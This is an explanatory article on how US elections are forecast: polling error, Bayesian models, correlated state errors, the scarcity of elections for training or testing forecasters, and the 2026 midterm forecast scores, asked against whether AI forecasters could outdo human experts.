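The small number of questions is a more serious problem for judging the winners. GreeneiBot2's average in the spring bot tournament had a margin of error of 3.7 points after 288 questions. If scores in the Cup vary as much between questions, the margin after 50 questions would be about 9 points. The best and worst of the ten Pros were less than 7 points apart in spring, so a 50-question contest could easily rank them in the wrong order.

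Some bots have done well repeatedly, which is harder to attribute to luck than a single good result. Mantic's bot was eighth in the summer 2025 Cup, fourth in the spring 2026 bot tournament and fifth in the August standings. Cassi was sixth in the same bot tournament and fourth in August, and laertes earned a place on the spring team that nearly matched the Pros. These results don't prove that any bot is as good as the best people, but together they make it unlikely that the leading bots are average forecasters that got lucky. The next Cup began on August 28 and, according to Metaculus (2026), runs until January 1, 2027.

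## How are elections forecast, and where does judgement come in?

Silver said on Conversations with Tyler that elections are an oddly hard problem because the mathematics is fairly complex, the data are sparse, and forecasters often have to make judgement calls on incomplete information. The last two reasons are closely connected, since a forecaster with plenty of data would seldom need to rely on judgement. The parts of a forecasting model show how much judgement is involved.

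Linzer's *Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting of Presidential Elections in the States* (2013) describes a model that combines state polls with a forecast based on the economy and the president's popularity. Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris extended it for *The Economist* in *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election* (2020) and published the code. Both models forecast each US state separately, because a candidate needs at least 270 of the 538 electoral votes to win and almost every state gives all its votes to the candidate who comes first.

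### From polls to a probability

Suppose a poll reaches 600 people, each of whom supports one of the two main candidates. Even if the pollster picks them at random, the number who choose the Democrat varies by chance, like the number of heads in 600 coin tosses. The standard deviation of the Democrat's share is about 2 points. Any error in the share is doubled in the margin between the candidates, because each point one gains is a point the other loses, so the margin's standard deviation is about 4 points. Researchers report polling errors on both scales.

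Pollsters also differ from one another in consistent ways. Some phone people and others use online panels, and some count only likely voters. *The Economist*'s model therefore treats each poll as a mixture of real opinion and several kinds of error. Han, Gelman and Vehtari (2025), in *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling*, write out the full equations. For a state poll, the main one is, in words:

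logit(expected share) = opinion in the state that day + polling error shared by all polls of the state + effects of the pollster, its method and the group it surveyed + random error

The logit of a share *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and using it keeps every forecast between 0 and 100%. Near 50%, a change of 0.04 in the logit changes the share by about one percentage point.

The program estimates a pollster's lean by comparing its results with other polls of the same race. If one firm's figures are usually 3 points better for Democrats, the program subtracts most of that difference. It also corrects for enthusiasm. When a candidate has a good week, their supporters become more willing to answer surveys, so the polls can swing even if few voters have changed their minds. Some pollsters prevent this by ensuring their samples have the right mix of Democrats and Republicans, and the program uses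 their results to correct the other polls. But these corrections rely on comparing pollsters with one another, so they can't reveal an error that every pollster makes.

Polls taken months before an election predict the result poorly, so both models also use fundamentals, which are predictors other than polls. Linzer took them from the political scientist Alan Abramowitz's "Time for Change" model, which predicts the national vote from economic growth in the second quarter, the president's approval rating in June, and whether the president's party has held office for at least two terms. Based on 15 earlier elections, the model predicted that Barack Obama would win 54.3% of the two-party vote in 2008, and he won 53.7%. To forecast each state, Linzer added the expected national gain of 5.5 points to the Democrats' 2004 share there and adjusted for the candidates' home states.

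The fundamentals serve as a first estimate of the result, which the polls then revise:

election-day opinion in a state ~ Normal(fundamentals forecast, *s*²)

The smaller *s* is, the less the polls can move the forecast. For the last ten weeks of the campaign, Linzer chose a value equivalent to about 5.6 points of vote share. Each source's weight is proportional to 1 divided by the square of its uncertainty. Suppose the fundamentals point to 52% and the polls to 49%. If the polls are uncertain by 2 points, they get 89% of the weight and the forecast is 49.3%. If they are uncertain by 5.6 points, like the fundamentals, both sources get equal weight and the forecast is 50.5%.

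Polls are more uncertain early in a campaign because opinion can still change. The models represent this as a random walk, in which opinion takes a small random step each day:

opinion today ~ Normal(opinion tomorrow, *σ*²)

The equation runs backwards from election day because the fundamentals predict the vote on that day. Random steps partly cancel out, so the typical drift grows with the square root of the number of days. In Linzer's reconstruction of the 2008 campaign, 98% of daily changes in a state's opinion were smaller than half a point, which implies a typical step of about 0.2 points. At that rate, opinion would typically drift by 1 point in 25 days and 2 points in 100.

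Both models also fill gaps in the polling. Pollsters surveyed Indiana only six times between May and August 2008, so Linzer's early estimates for it relied heavily on trends in the other 49 states.

Finally, the program simulates the election thousands of times. In each simulation it draws a result for every state and adds up the electoral votes. If the Democrat reaches 270 in 7,000 of 10,000 simulations, the forecast is a 70% chance of winning.

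With the polls available on election day in 2008, Linzer's model picked the winner in every state except Indiana and missed vote shares by an average of 1.4 points. However, this was a back-test on an election that Obama won comfortably. The model was also overconfident, as fewer than 80% of the state results fell inside its 90% intervals. Linzer attributed this mainly to states with few polls. Heidemanns and colleagues added a term for error shared by all pollsters, which Linzer's model lacked.

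Once somebody has chosen the settings for an election forecast, a program already does all the calculations, and anyone can download *The Economist*'s version. The complexity of the mathematics, which Silver pointed out, is therefore a weak reason to expect AI to struggle.

### What a two-point lead is worth

A candidate who leads by 2 points in the polling average will win unless the polls are wrong by more than 2 points in that candidate's favour. If errors on the margin follow a bell curve centred on zero, then:

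chance of winning = Φ(lead / standard deviation of the error)

Here Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the chance is Φ(0.67), about 75%. With 5 points, it is Φ(0.4), about 66%. Two forecasters who agree about the polls can therefore publish quite different probabilities.

The larger figure might reflect less accurate polls or a more distant election. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If the polling error is 3 points and opinion could drift by another 4 points on the margin, the total error is √(9 + 16) = 5 points. At the 2008 rate, a 4-point drift would take about 100 days.

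### How wrong the polls have been

*Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, by Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 state elections between 1998 and 2014. The typical error was 3.5 points on a candidate's share, about twice what the pollsters' stated margins of error implied. It was 2.5 points in polls for president and 3.9 in polls for governor.

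Averaging many polls reduces the errors that differ from one poll to the next, but not any error they share. Suppose each poll has a random error of 2 points and all the polls also overstate the same candidate by 2 points. A single poll is then typically wrong by √(4 + 4), or 2.8 points. Averaging 25 polls reduces the random part to 0.4 points, but the average is still wrong by about 2.

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues estimated that the shared error averaged 1.2 points of vote share in presidential races, 2.1 in Senate races and 2.3 in races for governor. That implies a standard deviation on the margin of about 3 points for a presidential race in one state and about 5 for a Senate race. On this evidence, a candidate who leads by 2 points on the eve of the election has about a 75% chance of winning the state in a presidential race and a 66% chance of winning a Senate race.

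Pollsters share errors because they face the same difficulties. Gelman (2021), in *Failure and Success in Political Polling and Election Forecasting*, notes that fewer than 10% of people respond to many political polls, and that pollsters must also guess who will vote. They weight their samples to match the population by age, education and other characteristics, but weighting doesn't help if the people who answer differ politically from people with the same characteristics who don't. Gelman's 2020 forecast with *The Economist* predicted that Joe Biden would win 54% of the two-party vote in Michigan and Wisconsin, and he won 51% in each.

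The *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling Report* (2025), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, measured recent polling errors. Its figures are for individual polls in the last two weeks before an election and cover presidential, congressional and state races.

| Election | Average error on the margin | Average lean of the polls |
|---|---|---|
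| 2016 | 5.2 points | 3.1 points towards Democrats |
| 2018 | – | 0.1 points towards Democrats |
| 2020 | 5.3 points | 4.6 points towards Democrats |
| 2022 | – | 0.6 points towards Republicans |
| 2024 | 3.3 points | 2.7 points towards Democrats |

Even a small polling error can put the wrong candidate ahead in a close race. According to *So, how did the polls do in 2024?*, a post in Silver's newsletter, polls have had the eventual winner ahead 78% of the time since 1998 but only 70% of the time in 2024, the lowest figure in the newsletter's database. Polling errors that year were fairly small, but the margins in many races were even smaller.

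The polls erred in the other direction in the Senate races of November 2026. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, compared the final polls of five organisations in the six states rated toss-ups, all of which Democrats won. The organisations' average errors on the margin ranged from 2.1 to 7.15 points, and every miss of more than 5 points understated the Democrat. James Talarico won Texas by 12.1 points, but *The New York Times* and Siena had put him ahead by 7.1, AtlasIntel by 5.9 and YouGov by 4.

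The smaller misses were more mixed in direction. AtlasIntel overstated the Democrats' margin in Alaska, Kansas, Maine and Ohio. Some of the larger misses may also have come from voters changing their minds after they were polled, since InsiderAdvantage finished its Kansas poll nearly three weeks before the election. Even so, a forecaster who shifted the polls towards Republicans based on the previous three presidential elections would have made the Texas forecast worse.

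### Why errors shared between states matter

A forecaster also has to consider whether polls in different states will be wrong in the same direction. Suppose seven states are exactly tied in the polls. If the errors are independent, each state is a separate coin toss, and the chance that the same candidate wins all seven is 2 × (1/2)⁷, or 1.6%.

Now suppose that each state's error is the sum of a national error and a local error of the same typical size, which gives any two states a correlation of 0.5. The Republican wins all seven states if the national error in his favour is larger than each of the seven local errors against him. Each of the eight errors is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance is 1 in 8. The Democrat has the same chance, so one of them wins all seven states 25% of the time. With a correlation of 0.75, that rises to about 46%.

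In 2024, the polls showed close races in seven swing states, and Donald Trump won all of them. AAPOR found that swing-state polls missed the margin by 2.3 points on average and leaned towards Democrats by 2.0, so nearly all of the error was in one direction. Forecasters had allowed for this, and about two weeks before the election Silver warned that a normal-sized polling error could give either candidate a sweep. The six Senate toss-ups of 2026 also all went the same way. That would happen 3% of the time if the races were independent coin tosses, but 29% of the time if they had a correlation of 0.5.

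Polling errors shared across states usually help the candidate who is behind. A candidate who trails narrowly in several states and needs to win most of them is unlikely to do so if the polls err separately in each, but a single national error in the candidate's favour could be enough. *Forecasting elections using compartmental models of infection* (2018) tested this with a model that uses equations from epidemiology. In 10,000 simulations of the 2016 election, Trump was about four times as likely to win when the errors of demographically similar states were linked as when all errors were independent.

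An earlier version of that study used the demographics of the wrong states, but correcting the mistake hardly changed the results. In that case, the fact that the errors were correlated mattered much more than exactly which states moved together.

### The judgement calls

The table lists the main choices in such a model and whether data could settle them.

| Choice | What modellers have done | Could data settle it? |
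|---|---|---|
| How far each pollster leans | Estimated it from other polls | Yes, relative to other pollsters, if the firm polls often |
| How quickly opinion drifts | Estimated it from polls during the campaign | Largely |
| How much weight to give the fundamentals | Linzer chose it and tested it on 2008 | Only slowly, as more elections take place |
| How large the polling error could be | Heidemanns and colleagues started from 3 points per poll, based on past elections | Fairly well |
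| Which way this year's polls are wrong | Assumed no lean on average | Not before the election |
| How closely errors in different states are related | Combined past results and demographics with a chosen weight | Partly |
| What to do when a party replaces its candidate | Relied on judgement | No |

The weight of the fundamentals matters most early in the campaign. Linzer wrote that no definitive model exists and that how much to trust a baseline forecast "is left to the analyst". In 2008, political scientists' published forecasts included a 72% chance that Obama would win, a toss-up, and an 83% chance that John McCain would win. Two months before the election, Linzer's model gave Obama an almost certain win if it started from "Time for Change", but an 87% chance if it started from each state's average vote in the previous four elections. By election day the polls had made this difference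 negligible.

Forecasters can instead estimate the weights from past campaigns. Lindsay and Allen (2024), in *A Dynamic Forecast*, compared previous election results and polls from the same point in earlier campaigns with how those elections turned out. Their method automatically gives polls more weight as the election approaches, and on September 1, 2024 it gave Kamala Harris a 57% chance of winning. But forecasters still have to decide which earlier campaigns are relevant. Silver told Cowen that the incumbent's advantage had largely disappeared, and that the decades after the Second World War, when presidents often won re-election by a landslide, were unusual in American history. If he is right, a model trained on those decades will overestimate an incumbent's chances.

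Researchers can measure the typical size of the polling error in hundreds of state races, but its direction is much harder to predict. Han and colleagues point out that no amount of polling in one campaign can reveal an error that all the polls share. They reran *The Economist*'s model on the 2016 election as it stood two weeks before the vote, with the added assumption that the polls favoured one party by about one point of vote share. A headline forecast of 80% or more was highly sensitive to this change. In the earlier example, one point of share is two points on the margin, which would erase the lead and reduce a 75% chance to 50%.

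A forecaster may still have reason to expect polls to err in a particular direction. *US midterm elections 2026* (2026), an election-day forecast by the polling company Focaldata, argued that recent polling errors formed a pattern with a known cause. Republicans who distrust institutions are less likely to answer surveys and more likely to stay loyal to their party. Among people who voted for Trump in 2016, 90% of those with no trust in the news media supported him again in 2020, compared with 66% of those with at least moderate trust. A poll can therefore include the right number of Republicans and still understate the Republican vote.

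That explanation is sensible and fits all three presidential elections from 2016 to 2024. But polls in the 2018 and 2022 midterms had hardly any lean, and AAPOR found that since the 1930s polls had understated each party about equally often. The forecaster had to decide whether 2026 would resemble the elections with Trump on the ballot or the midterms without him. The Senate results suggest that even assuming almost no lean, as in those midterms, was too favourable to Republicans.

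To set the correlation between states, *The Economist*'s modellers gave three-quarters of the weight to similarities between states and one-quarter to a pattern in which all states move together equally. Han and colleagues call the three-quarters weight heuristic and say that nobody has systematically validated this method. Raising that weight to 0.99 spread the simulated electoral-vote totals more widely, while lowering it to 0.51 bunched them together. Heidemanns and colleagues report that they adjusted the correlations until the model gave reasonable results, so their judgement of what was reasonable became part of the forecast.

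Forecasters can account for some changes mostly with arithmetic, even when those changes seem to require judgement. For example, states redrew many congressional districts before the 2026 elections, and forecasters can estimate the effect by adding up old votes within the new boundaries. *US midterms 2026* (Fisher, 2026) cites a calculation that winning all the most competitive districts would give Democrats 235 seats under the 2024 boundaries but only 223 under the new ones. Forecasters still have to predict how people will vote next time.

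A change of candidate is much harder to deal with. Biden withdrew from the presidential race on July 21, 2024, the day before Silver spoke to Cowen, and Harris replaced him. No other president in the era of modern polling had left the race so late. Forecasters had to decide whether to treat Harris as an incumbent, how much of Biden's unpopularity she would inherit, and whether earlier polls that asked about her as a hypothetical candidate were any use.

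*Understanding Biden's Exit and the 2024 Election*, by Enns, Colner and colleagues, uses a model that predicts each state's vote from the state's economy and its approval of the president. In 2020 the model got every state right except Georgia, using approval ratings from at least 104 days before the election. The same cut-off in 2024 would have fallen three days after Biden withdrew, so nearly all the ratings would have dated from when he was still running. Deciding how well they applied to Harris required judgement.

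Heidemanns and colleagues left events of this kind out of their 2020 model, including the possible death of a candidate or a new wave of COVID-19 in late October, because they included only what they felt confident modelling. Gelman reports that prediction markets gave Biden a 60 to 70% chance that year while poll-based models gave him 80 or 90%, and suggests that part of the gap reflected risks the models left out, such as disputes over postal votes. Biden won, but a single result can't show which probability was better.

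Cowen's original question allowed the AI system to interview Silver for half an hour before making its forecast. Silver might be able to pass on most of his important settings in that time, since there are few of them. The AI system could then run his model as well as he could, at least until something unexpected happened. To forecast better than Silver, it would have to choose better settings, and past elections offer little evidence about which ones are better.

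## Why are there too few elections to train or test a forecaster?

A forecaster learns from past elections which signs to trust, and people use later elections to check whether the forecaster is any good. Presidential elections are too rare for either purpose. A modeller can easily build a formula that fits the few past elections but fails on future ones, and people may not notice for decades because there are so few new elections to test it on.

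### Learning from about twenty elections

Gallup's polls began in the 1930s, and the US held 23 presidential elections from 1936 to 2024. In *The presidential election isn't a toss-up*, Silver (2024) counted the 2024 election as the 20th since the Second World War but only roughly the 10th or 12th with robust state-by-state polling.

A model trained on a small sample is likely to overfit, meaning that it fits accidents of the past that won't happen again. Mind Matters (2020) gives a deliberately absurd example, a model that uses nine weather variables to "predict" the ten presidential elections from 1980 to 2016. A formula with nine predictors and a constant has ten adjustable numbers, so it can reproduce all ten results exactly, even if the weather has nothing to do with voting.

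Using fewer predictors reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If a modeller fits 20 elections with predictors unrelated to voting, each predictor will on average appear to explain about 5% of the variation in the vote. Five of them together will appear to explain about a quarter.

The modeller may also have tried many predictors before choosing a few. Suppose someone compares 1,000 irrelevant yes-or-no facts, such as whether a certain baseball team had a winning season, with the winners of 20 elections. Each fact has a 0.6% chance of matching at least 16 of the 20 results, so about six of the 1,000 will. Someone who saw only those six might think they predict elections, but each has a 50% chance of being right about the next one.

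Economic growth is a more sensible predictor than the weather, but modellers can defensibly measure it through output, incomes or jobs, over a quarter or a year. Silver wrote that there are "basically infinite" ways to include such factors, and that data scientists often make overfitting worse with the fancy techniques they use to avoid it. His own model gave fundamentals about 30% of the weight in June 2024 and reduced that to zero by election day. Lauderdale and Linzer (2015), in *Under-performing, over-performing, or just performing?*, argue that most fundamentals-based forecasts overstate how much we can learn from history, because they generally overlook uncertainty about the size of each effect and about which predictors belong in the model.

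A modeller can learn more from each election by predicting vote shares instead of winners. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020), in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, make this point about the "13 keys to the presidency", a checklist that supposedly picked every winner for several decades. Almost any method would have picked the winners of landslides such as 1964, 1972 and 1984. Elections such as 1960 and 2000 were so close that picking the winner deserves no more credit than calling a coin toss. Vote shares are informative in both kinds of election.

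### Why old elections may mislead

Modellers can include older elections to get more data, but voters and polls have changed. Pollsters moved from face-to-face interviews to the telephone and then, in many cases, to the internet, so polling errors in 1948 may be of little use for predicting those in 2028. Using only US presidential elections since 2000 would leave a modeller with seven.

This choice can change a forecast a great deal. In July 2024, while Joe Biden was still running, FiveThirtyEight's model gave each party a 50% chance of winning, and *The Economist*'s gave Republicans 75%. Gelman (2024), in *My comments on Nate Silver's comments on the Fivethirtyeight election forecast*, traced much of the difference to how much movement in opinion each model allowed for before November. FiveThirtyEight had estimated this from polls since 1948, including years such as 1988, when the polls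 swung heavily. Silver, who had left FiveThirtyEight by then, objected that polls move much less now because few voters in a polarised country change sides.

The older polls made FiveThirtyEight's forecast very uncertain. Its 95% range for Pennsylvania ran from a Biden win by 18 points to a Trump win by 17. Silver thought this too wide, but Gelman pointed out that the range in Silver's own August 2020 forecast for Florida was almost as wide, at 32 points compared with 35. Silver could reasonably have accepted a wide range for 2020 and rejected this one, since 2020 was a more unusual year, but he had no large sample of similar elections to show which range was right.

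Silver also thought FiveThirtyEight gave Biden too much credit for being the incumbent. Its fundamentals predicted that Biden would win the popular vote by 3.3 points, while Silver's predicted about 2.5. The gap of roughly 0.8 points mattered because the race was close.

Gelman and colleagues explain that polarisation makes vote shares easier to predict, because most people stick with their party, but makes the winner harder to predict, because the parties are more evenly matched. Suppose a forecast of the vote share is typically wrong by 2 points. A candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote then has a 99% chance of winning the popular vote, and moving the forecast by a point hardly changes that. For a candidate forecast to get 50%, adding a point to the forecast raises the chance of winning from 50% to 69%.

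Machine learning has done best where data are plentiful. Economist Writing Every Day's *When will computers accurately predict elections?* contrasts elections with chess, which the program AlphaZero learned by playing millions of games against itself. AlphaZero could do this because the rules of chess determine who has won, but there are no such rules for how people vote. A program can simulate a million elections, but the simulated voters will behave as the programmer assumed, so the results can't be used to check whether that assumption was wrong.

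The blog gives a more hopeful view of forecasting the House of Representatives, where a decade brings about 2,000 races, compared with two or three for president. Silver likewise thinks forecasters of sport and Congress can come closer to showing that one assumption is better than another, but he dismisses the possibility for presidential elections.

### How long it would take to identify a good forecaster

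Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated how many elections it would take to show that a forecaster is skilled. They first compared the forecaster with the weakest possible rival, a pundit who picks the winner by tossing a coin. They assumed that the forecaster is equally likely to be right every time, that elections are independent, and that the pundit has none of the forecaster's information. These assumptions make each election as informative as possible.

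The table shows how long it takes before the forecaster has a 95% chance of having picked more winners than the pundit.

| How often the forecaster picks the winner | Elections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

FiveThirtyEight picked three of the four winners from 2008 to 2020, which matches the 75% row. After one election, a forecaster that accurate has a 37.5% chance of being ahead of the pundit, a 12.5% chance of being behind, and a 50% chance of being level.

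Grimmer and colleagues then scored probabilities instead of picks. They imagined that one side has an 89% chance of winning every election, FiveThirtyEight's final figure for Biden in 2020, and that one forecaster always says 89%. This perfect forecaster would need 28 years to reliably outscore someone who always says 50%, 204 years for someone who always says 75%, and 2,588 years for someone who always says 85%.

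A simpler case shows why the numbers are so large. Suppose the favourite's true chance of winning is always 75%, and one forecaster says 75% every time while another says 65%.

- If the favourite wins, they score 0.0625 and 0.1225, so the better forecaster gains 0.06.
- If the favourite loses, they score 0.5625 and 0.4225, so the better forecaster loses 0.14.
- On average, the better forecaster gains 0.75 × 0.06 − 0.25 × 0.14 = 0.01 per election.

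The average gain is small compared with the variation between elections, which has a standard deviation of 0.087. After *n* independent elections, the standard error of the average is 0.087 / √*n*, so the expected gain reaches two standard errors only after 300 elections, or 1,200 years. After 23 elections, as many as there have been since 1936, the worse forecaster would still be ahead 35% of the time. Halving the difference between the forecasts quadruples the number of elections needed, so telling 75% from 70% would take 1,200 elections.

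The same calculation applies if one of the forecasters is an AI system. In 2024, Cowen asked when AI would forecast the next presidential election better than Silver. AI could be better than Silver for a long time before presidential election results showed it.

Checking one forecaster's calibration is hard too. Gelman and colleagues calculate that if ten independent events are each given a 70% chance, anywhere from five to nine could happen without casting doubt on the forecasts. A well-calibrated 95% range for the national vote should miss the result about once in 20 presidential elections, or once in 80 years.

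### Why states and districts add so little

Each presidential election also produces results in 50 states and the District of Columbia, which looks like a much larger test. But because states share polling errors, a forecaster who is right about Wisconsin was probably going to be right about Michigan. Grimmer and colleagues express this in a formula. If a forecaster calls *N* states in each of *T* elections, then:

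variance of measured accuracy = *σ*²(1 − *ρ*) / (*N* × *T*) + *σ*²*ρ* / *T*

Here *σ*² is the variance of a single call, and *ρ* is the correlation between calling one state correctly and calling another correctly in the same year. Adding states shrinks the first term but not the second, which only more elections can reduce.

If *ρ* is 0.2, fifty states count as 50 / (1 + 49 × 0.2), or about 4.6, independent tests. The 435 House districts count as about 4.95, and adding more districts could never raise the total above five. Many of these contests are also so one-sided that every forecaster gets them right.

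Grimmer and colleagues simulated thousands of years of elections by drawing whole electoral maps from FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model, which made FiveThirtyEight's forecast perfect by construction. They then counted how many elections it took for its record to become reliably better than those of *The Economist*, the prediction market PredictIt, a forecast called The Cycle, and FiveThirtyEight's own outdated forecast from 2016.

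With Brier scores for every state, it took 14 to 22 elections, or 56 to 88 years. With the average error in electoral votes, it took 156 years to separate the perfect forecast from the outdated one, 2,612 years to separate it from The Cycle, and more than 4,000 years to separate it from *The Economist*. State results help, but they don't fully show which forecaster is best at predicting the national result, because a forecaster can do better across all the states and still do worse in the few that decide the presidency. It would take longer with real elections, because the simulation assumed that politics would never change.

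Grimmer and colleagues also compared forecasts based on polls with forecasts based on fundamentals. From 2008 to 2020, their average errors in the two-party vote were almost identical, at 0.9 and 1.0 points. The polls did better in the first two elections and the fundamentals in the last two. The comparison favors the fundamentals, because their figure for each year is an average of at least ten forecasts, and averaging cancels out some of the errors.

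### How forecasters replied

Gelman (2024), in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?*, agreed that the sample is small but thought the paper overstated its case. He objected that the paper scored only who won when it compared forecasters with a coin. A good model in 1984 would have predicted that Ronald Reagan would get about 60% of the two-party vote, and a forecaster who expected a tie would have been wrong by nine or ten points. We can learn a lot about who understands voters from a single election like that, but the coin-toss comparison counts it as one correct guess.

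In a reply that Gelman published, Morris pointed out that a coin-tosser doesn't know that Wyoming will vote Republican and Connecticut Democratic, and would lose badly on states like these. He proposed a harder comparison, with a pundit who expects each state to vote as it did last time. In another reply, the economist Rajiv Sethi, who studies prediction markets, suspected that anyone who bet on coin-toss odds would lose a lot of money. Sethi has tested models by imagining a trader who believes each model's forecasts and measuring the trader's profit in a real market. This uses the whole campaign and not just its last day, though the contracts in his test came from only two election years.

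The paper answered that a forecaster who had been right 85% of the time since 1980 could not be told apart from the coin-tosser until 2028, and that a better-informed pundit would be even harder to beat. It accepted that such models teach us something about politics, but objected to their probabilities on the grounds that nobody could check them.

Gelman has the better argument about coin flips, because vote margins show quite quickly that good forecasts contain information. But beating a coin flip is a very low standard, and he agreed that accuracy alone can't identify the best of several reasonable forecasts. He wrote that he would not claim his own model for *The Economist* was the best, because "there's just no way to know".

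A single result can still count heavily against a very confident forecast, such as the 99% chance of winning that some models gave Hillary Clinton in 2016. Silver argues that those models would have been wrong even if she had won, because they treated similar states such as Michigan and Wisconsin as largely unrelated. Anyone could have checked that assumption against earlier elections. Forecasters can therefore test some parts of a model without waiting for more presidential elections, even if the final probability remains almost untestable.

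### The 2026 midterms as a test

Republicans held the Senate 53 to 47 before the elections of November 3, 2026, and Democrats needed to gain four seats for control. Democrats won a majority of 56 to 44, according to The National's *Mary Peltola wins Alaska to secure 56-44 Senate majority for Democrats* (2026).

The final forecasts differed on the Senate. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, lists most of them, including the one from FiftyPlusOne, the forecasting site he now runs. Stanton (2026), in *Who will win the midterms?*, gives the figure for Decision Desk HQ, a company that reports and forecasts elections. The last two columns show each forecast's Brier score and the score it would have received if Republicans had kept control.

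| Forecaster | Chance of a Democratic Senate | Brier score | Score if Republicans had won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver Bulletin (Silver's model) | 82% | 0.032 | 0.672 |
| FiftyPlusOne | 79% | 0.044 | 0.624 |
| Polymarket | 76% | 0.058 | 0.578 |
| Kalshi (a prediction market) | 75.5% | 0.060 | 0.570 |
| Decision Desk HQ | 65% | 0.123 | 0.423 |
| *The Economist* | About 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A Republican win would have reversed the ranking. On a single yes-or-no question, the Brier score ranks forecasters by the probability they gave the winner, so someone who gave the winner a 100% chance without looking at a poll would have scored best.

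The result is still only weak evidence about which forecast was right. Silver Bulletin gave the outcome 82% and *The Economist* gave it 50%, so someone who had thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right should now put 62% on Silver Bulletin's. The same calculation for Silver Bulletin against FiftyPlusOne gives 51%. If Silver Bulletin's 82% were exactly right at every election, its expected lead in score over a forecaster who always said 50% would take about 23 elections, or 46 years, to reach two standard errors. Against a forecaster who always said 79%, it would take about 2,600 elections.

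The House was even less useful for comparing forecasters, because every forecaster Morris tracked gave Democrats an 84 to 98% chance of winning it, and they did. Morris acknowledges that very small differences in modelling could have put any of these forecasters first.

Seat counts and margins reveal forecasting errors that a score based only on winners would miss. Stanton reports predictions of 235 Democratic House seats from *The Economist*, 239 from Sabato's Crystal Ball and 241 from Decision Desk HQ. Two days after the vote, Morris put the total at 255 to 260. By that count, all three forecasts were too low by at least 14 seats, which is better evidence about the polls they relied on than about which forecast was best. In Texas, *The Economist*'s median simulation correctly had the Democrat winning, but by less than a point, and he won by 12.1, according to Stevenson's comparison of the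 final polls with the results.

The Senate races were also not independent of each other. On election day, Political Wire's *The Final Forecasts* (2026) quoted Morris as expecting 54 Democratic seats if the polls missed as they had in the 2018 and 2022 midterms, but only 50 if they missed as in recent presidential years. Morris and Marriner (2026), in *The final polls and race ratings show a late shift toward Democrats*, explained that Democrats' leads in four states were small enough for one polling error to erase them all. Scoring those four states separately would mostly measure the same error four times.

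### Who came first depends on who is scoring

In FiftyPlusOne's ranking, Morris placed the site's own model second overall on six measures of accuracy, behind Silver Bulletin, and first for control of the House. He also reports that it beat Kalshi at forecasting control of both chambers on all 95 days from August 1 to the election. But all 95 comparisons were scored against the same two results, one per chamber. FiftyPlusOne gave Democrats a higher chance than the markets did for almost the whole period, so their win put it ahead on nearly every day.

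*The New York Times* made a separate, more independent comparison. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes the newspaper's finding that markets did no better than election forecasts for most of the campaign, but did better near election day, as the polls and forecasts became stale. *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* (Morris, 2026) reports that the comparison scored individual races and ranked FiftyPlusOne first over the whole campaign, although markets were ahead of it in the last few days.

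Superforecasters also did well, although the company that employs them again did the scoring. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts for 16 races on the day before the election. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101. Good Judgment published these figures before Alaska had a winner, assuming that the Democrat would win, and she did. If she had lost, the scores would have been 0.108 and 0.130, so the result of one race could change either score by more than the difference between them.

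The superforecasters' whole lead over Polymarket comes from five races, in Iowa, Kansas, Michigan, Ohio and South Carolina. In each one they gave the Democrat a higher chance than Polymarket did, and the Democrat won. In South Carolina they gave her only 30%, but Polymarket gave her 26%. Five separate correct judgements would be fairly impressive, but the superforecasters may simply have been more optimistic about Democrats everywhere, which would be closer to one correct judgement. 16 races are too few to tell which it was.

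## Can machine learning get round the shortage of elections?

A program that learns only from US presidential elections has about twenty examples. Researchers have looked for more examples by pooling elections from many countries, by predicting each person's vote from personal data, and by having language models stand in for voters. A general AI forecaster doesn't have to learn from elections alone, because it reads polls, markets and news much as a person would.

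### Pooling elections from many countries

*Improving election prediction internationally* (Kennedy, Wojcik and Lazer, 2017) used data on more than 500 direct elections for a president or other chief executive in 86 countries, along with polls from 146 election rounds. Its models correctly predicted the winner in 80 to 90% of the elections they were not trained on. The study also included two live forecasting experiments.

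Pooling elections from many countries makes forecasters much quicker to test. If 86 countries each vote every five years, they hold about 17 elections a year. A forecaster who picks 85% of winners could reliably outdo a coin-tosser in less than a year, instead of the 48 years it takes with US elections alone. Telling apart the two forecasters who give favourites 75% and 65% would take about 17 years instead of 1,200. But a forecaster who does well across all these countries might still be poor at forecasting American elections.

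A success rate of 80 to 90% is also hard to interpret without knowing how easy the elections were to predict. In a later post on the political science blog Mischiefs of Faction, the researchers said that their 146 rounds came from both democratic and non-democratic countries. The winner is usually easy to predict when a president controls the courts and the television stations. Northeastern University, where Lazer worked, put the success rate at 87.9% for elections in which the incumbent was running. If incumbents won 80% of those, someone who always picked the incumbent would have done almost as well.

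Pooling elections from many countries helps less with learning, because countries differ. Suppose a modeller wants to know how many points of vote share a US president gains from being the incumbent, and results vary by about 4 points for other reasons. With 20 US elections, half of them with an incumbent, the estimate has a standard error of 4 × √(1/10 + 1/10), or 1.8 points. With 500 elections worldwide, the standard error falls to 0.4 points, but the estimate is for the average country. If the true gain varies between countries with a standard deviation of 2 points, the world average is only a rough guide to the American figure, and combining it with the 20 US elections leaves an uncertainty of 1.3 points. The extra 480 elections therefore remove about a quarter of the uncertainty, whereas they would remove about four-fifths if the gain were the same in every country.

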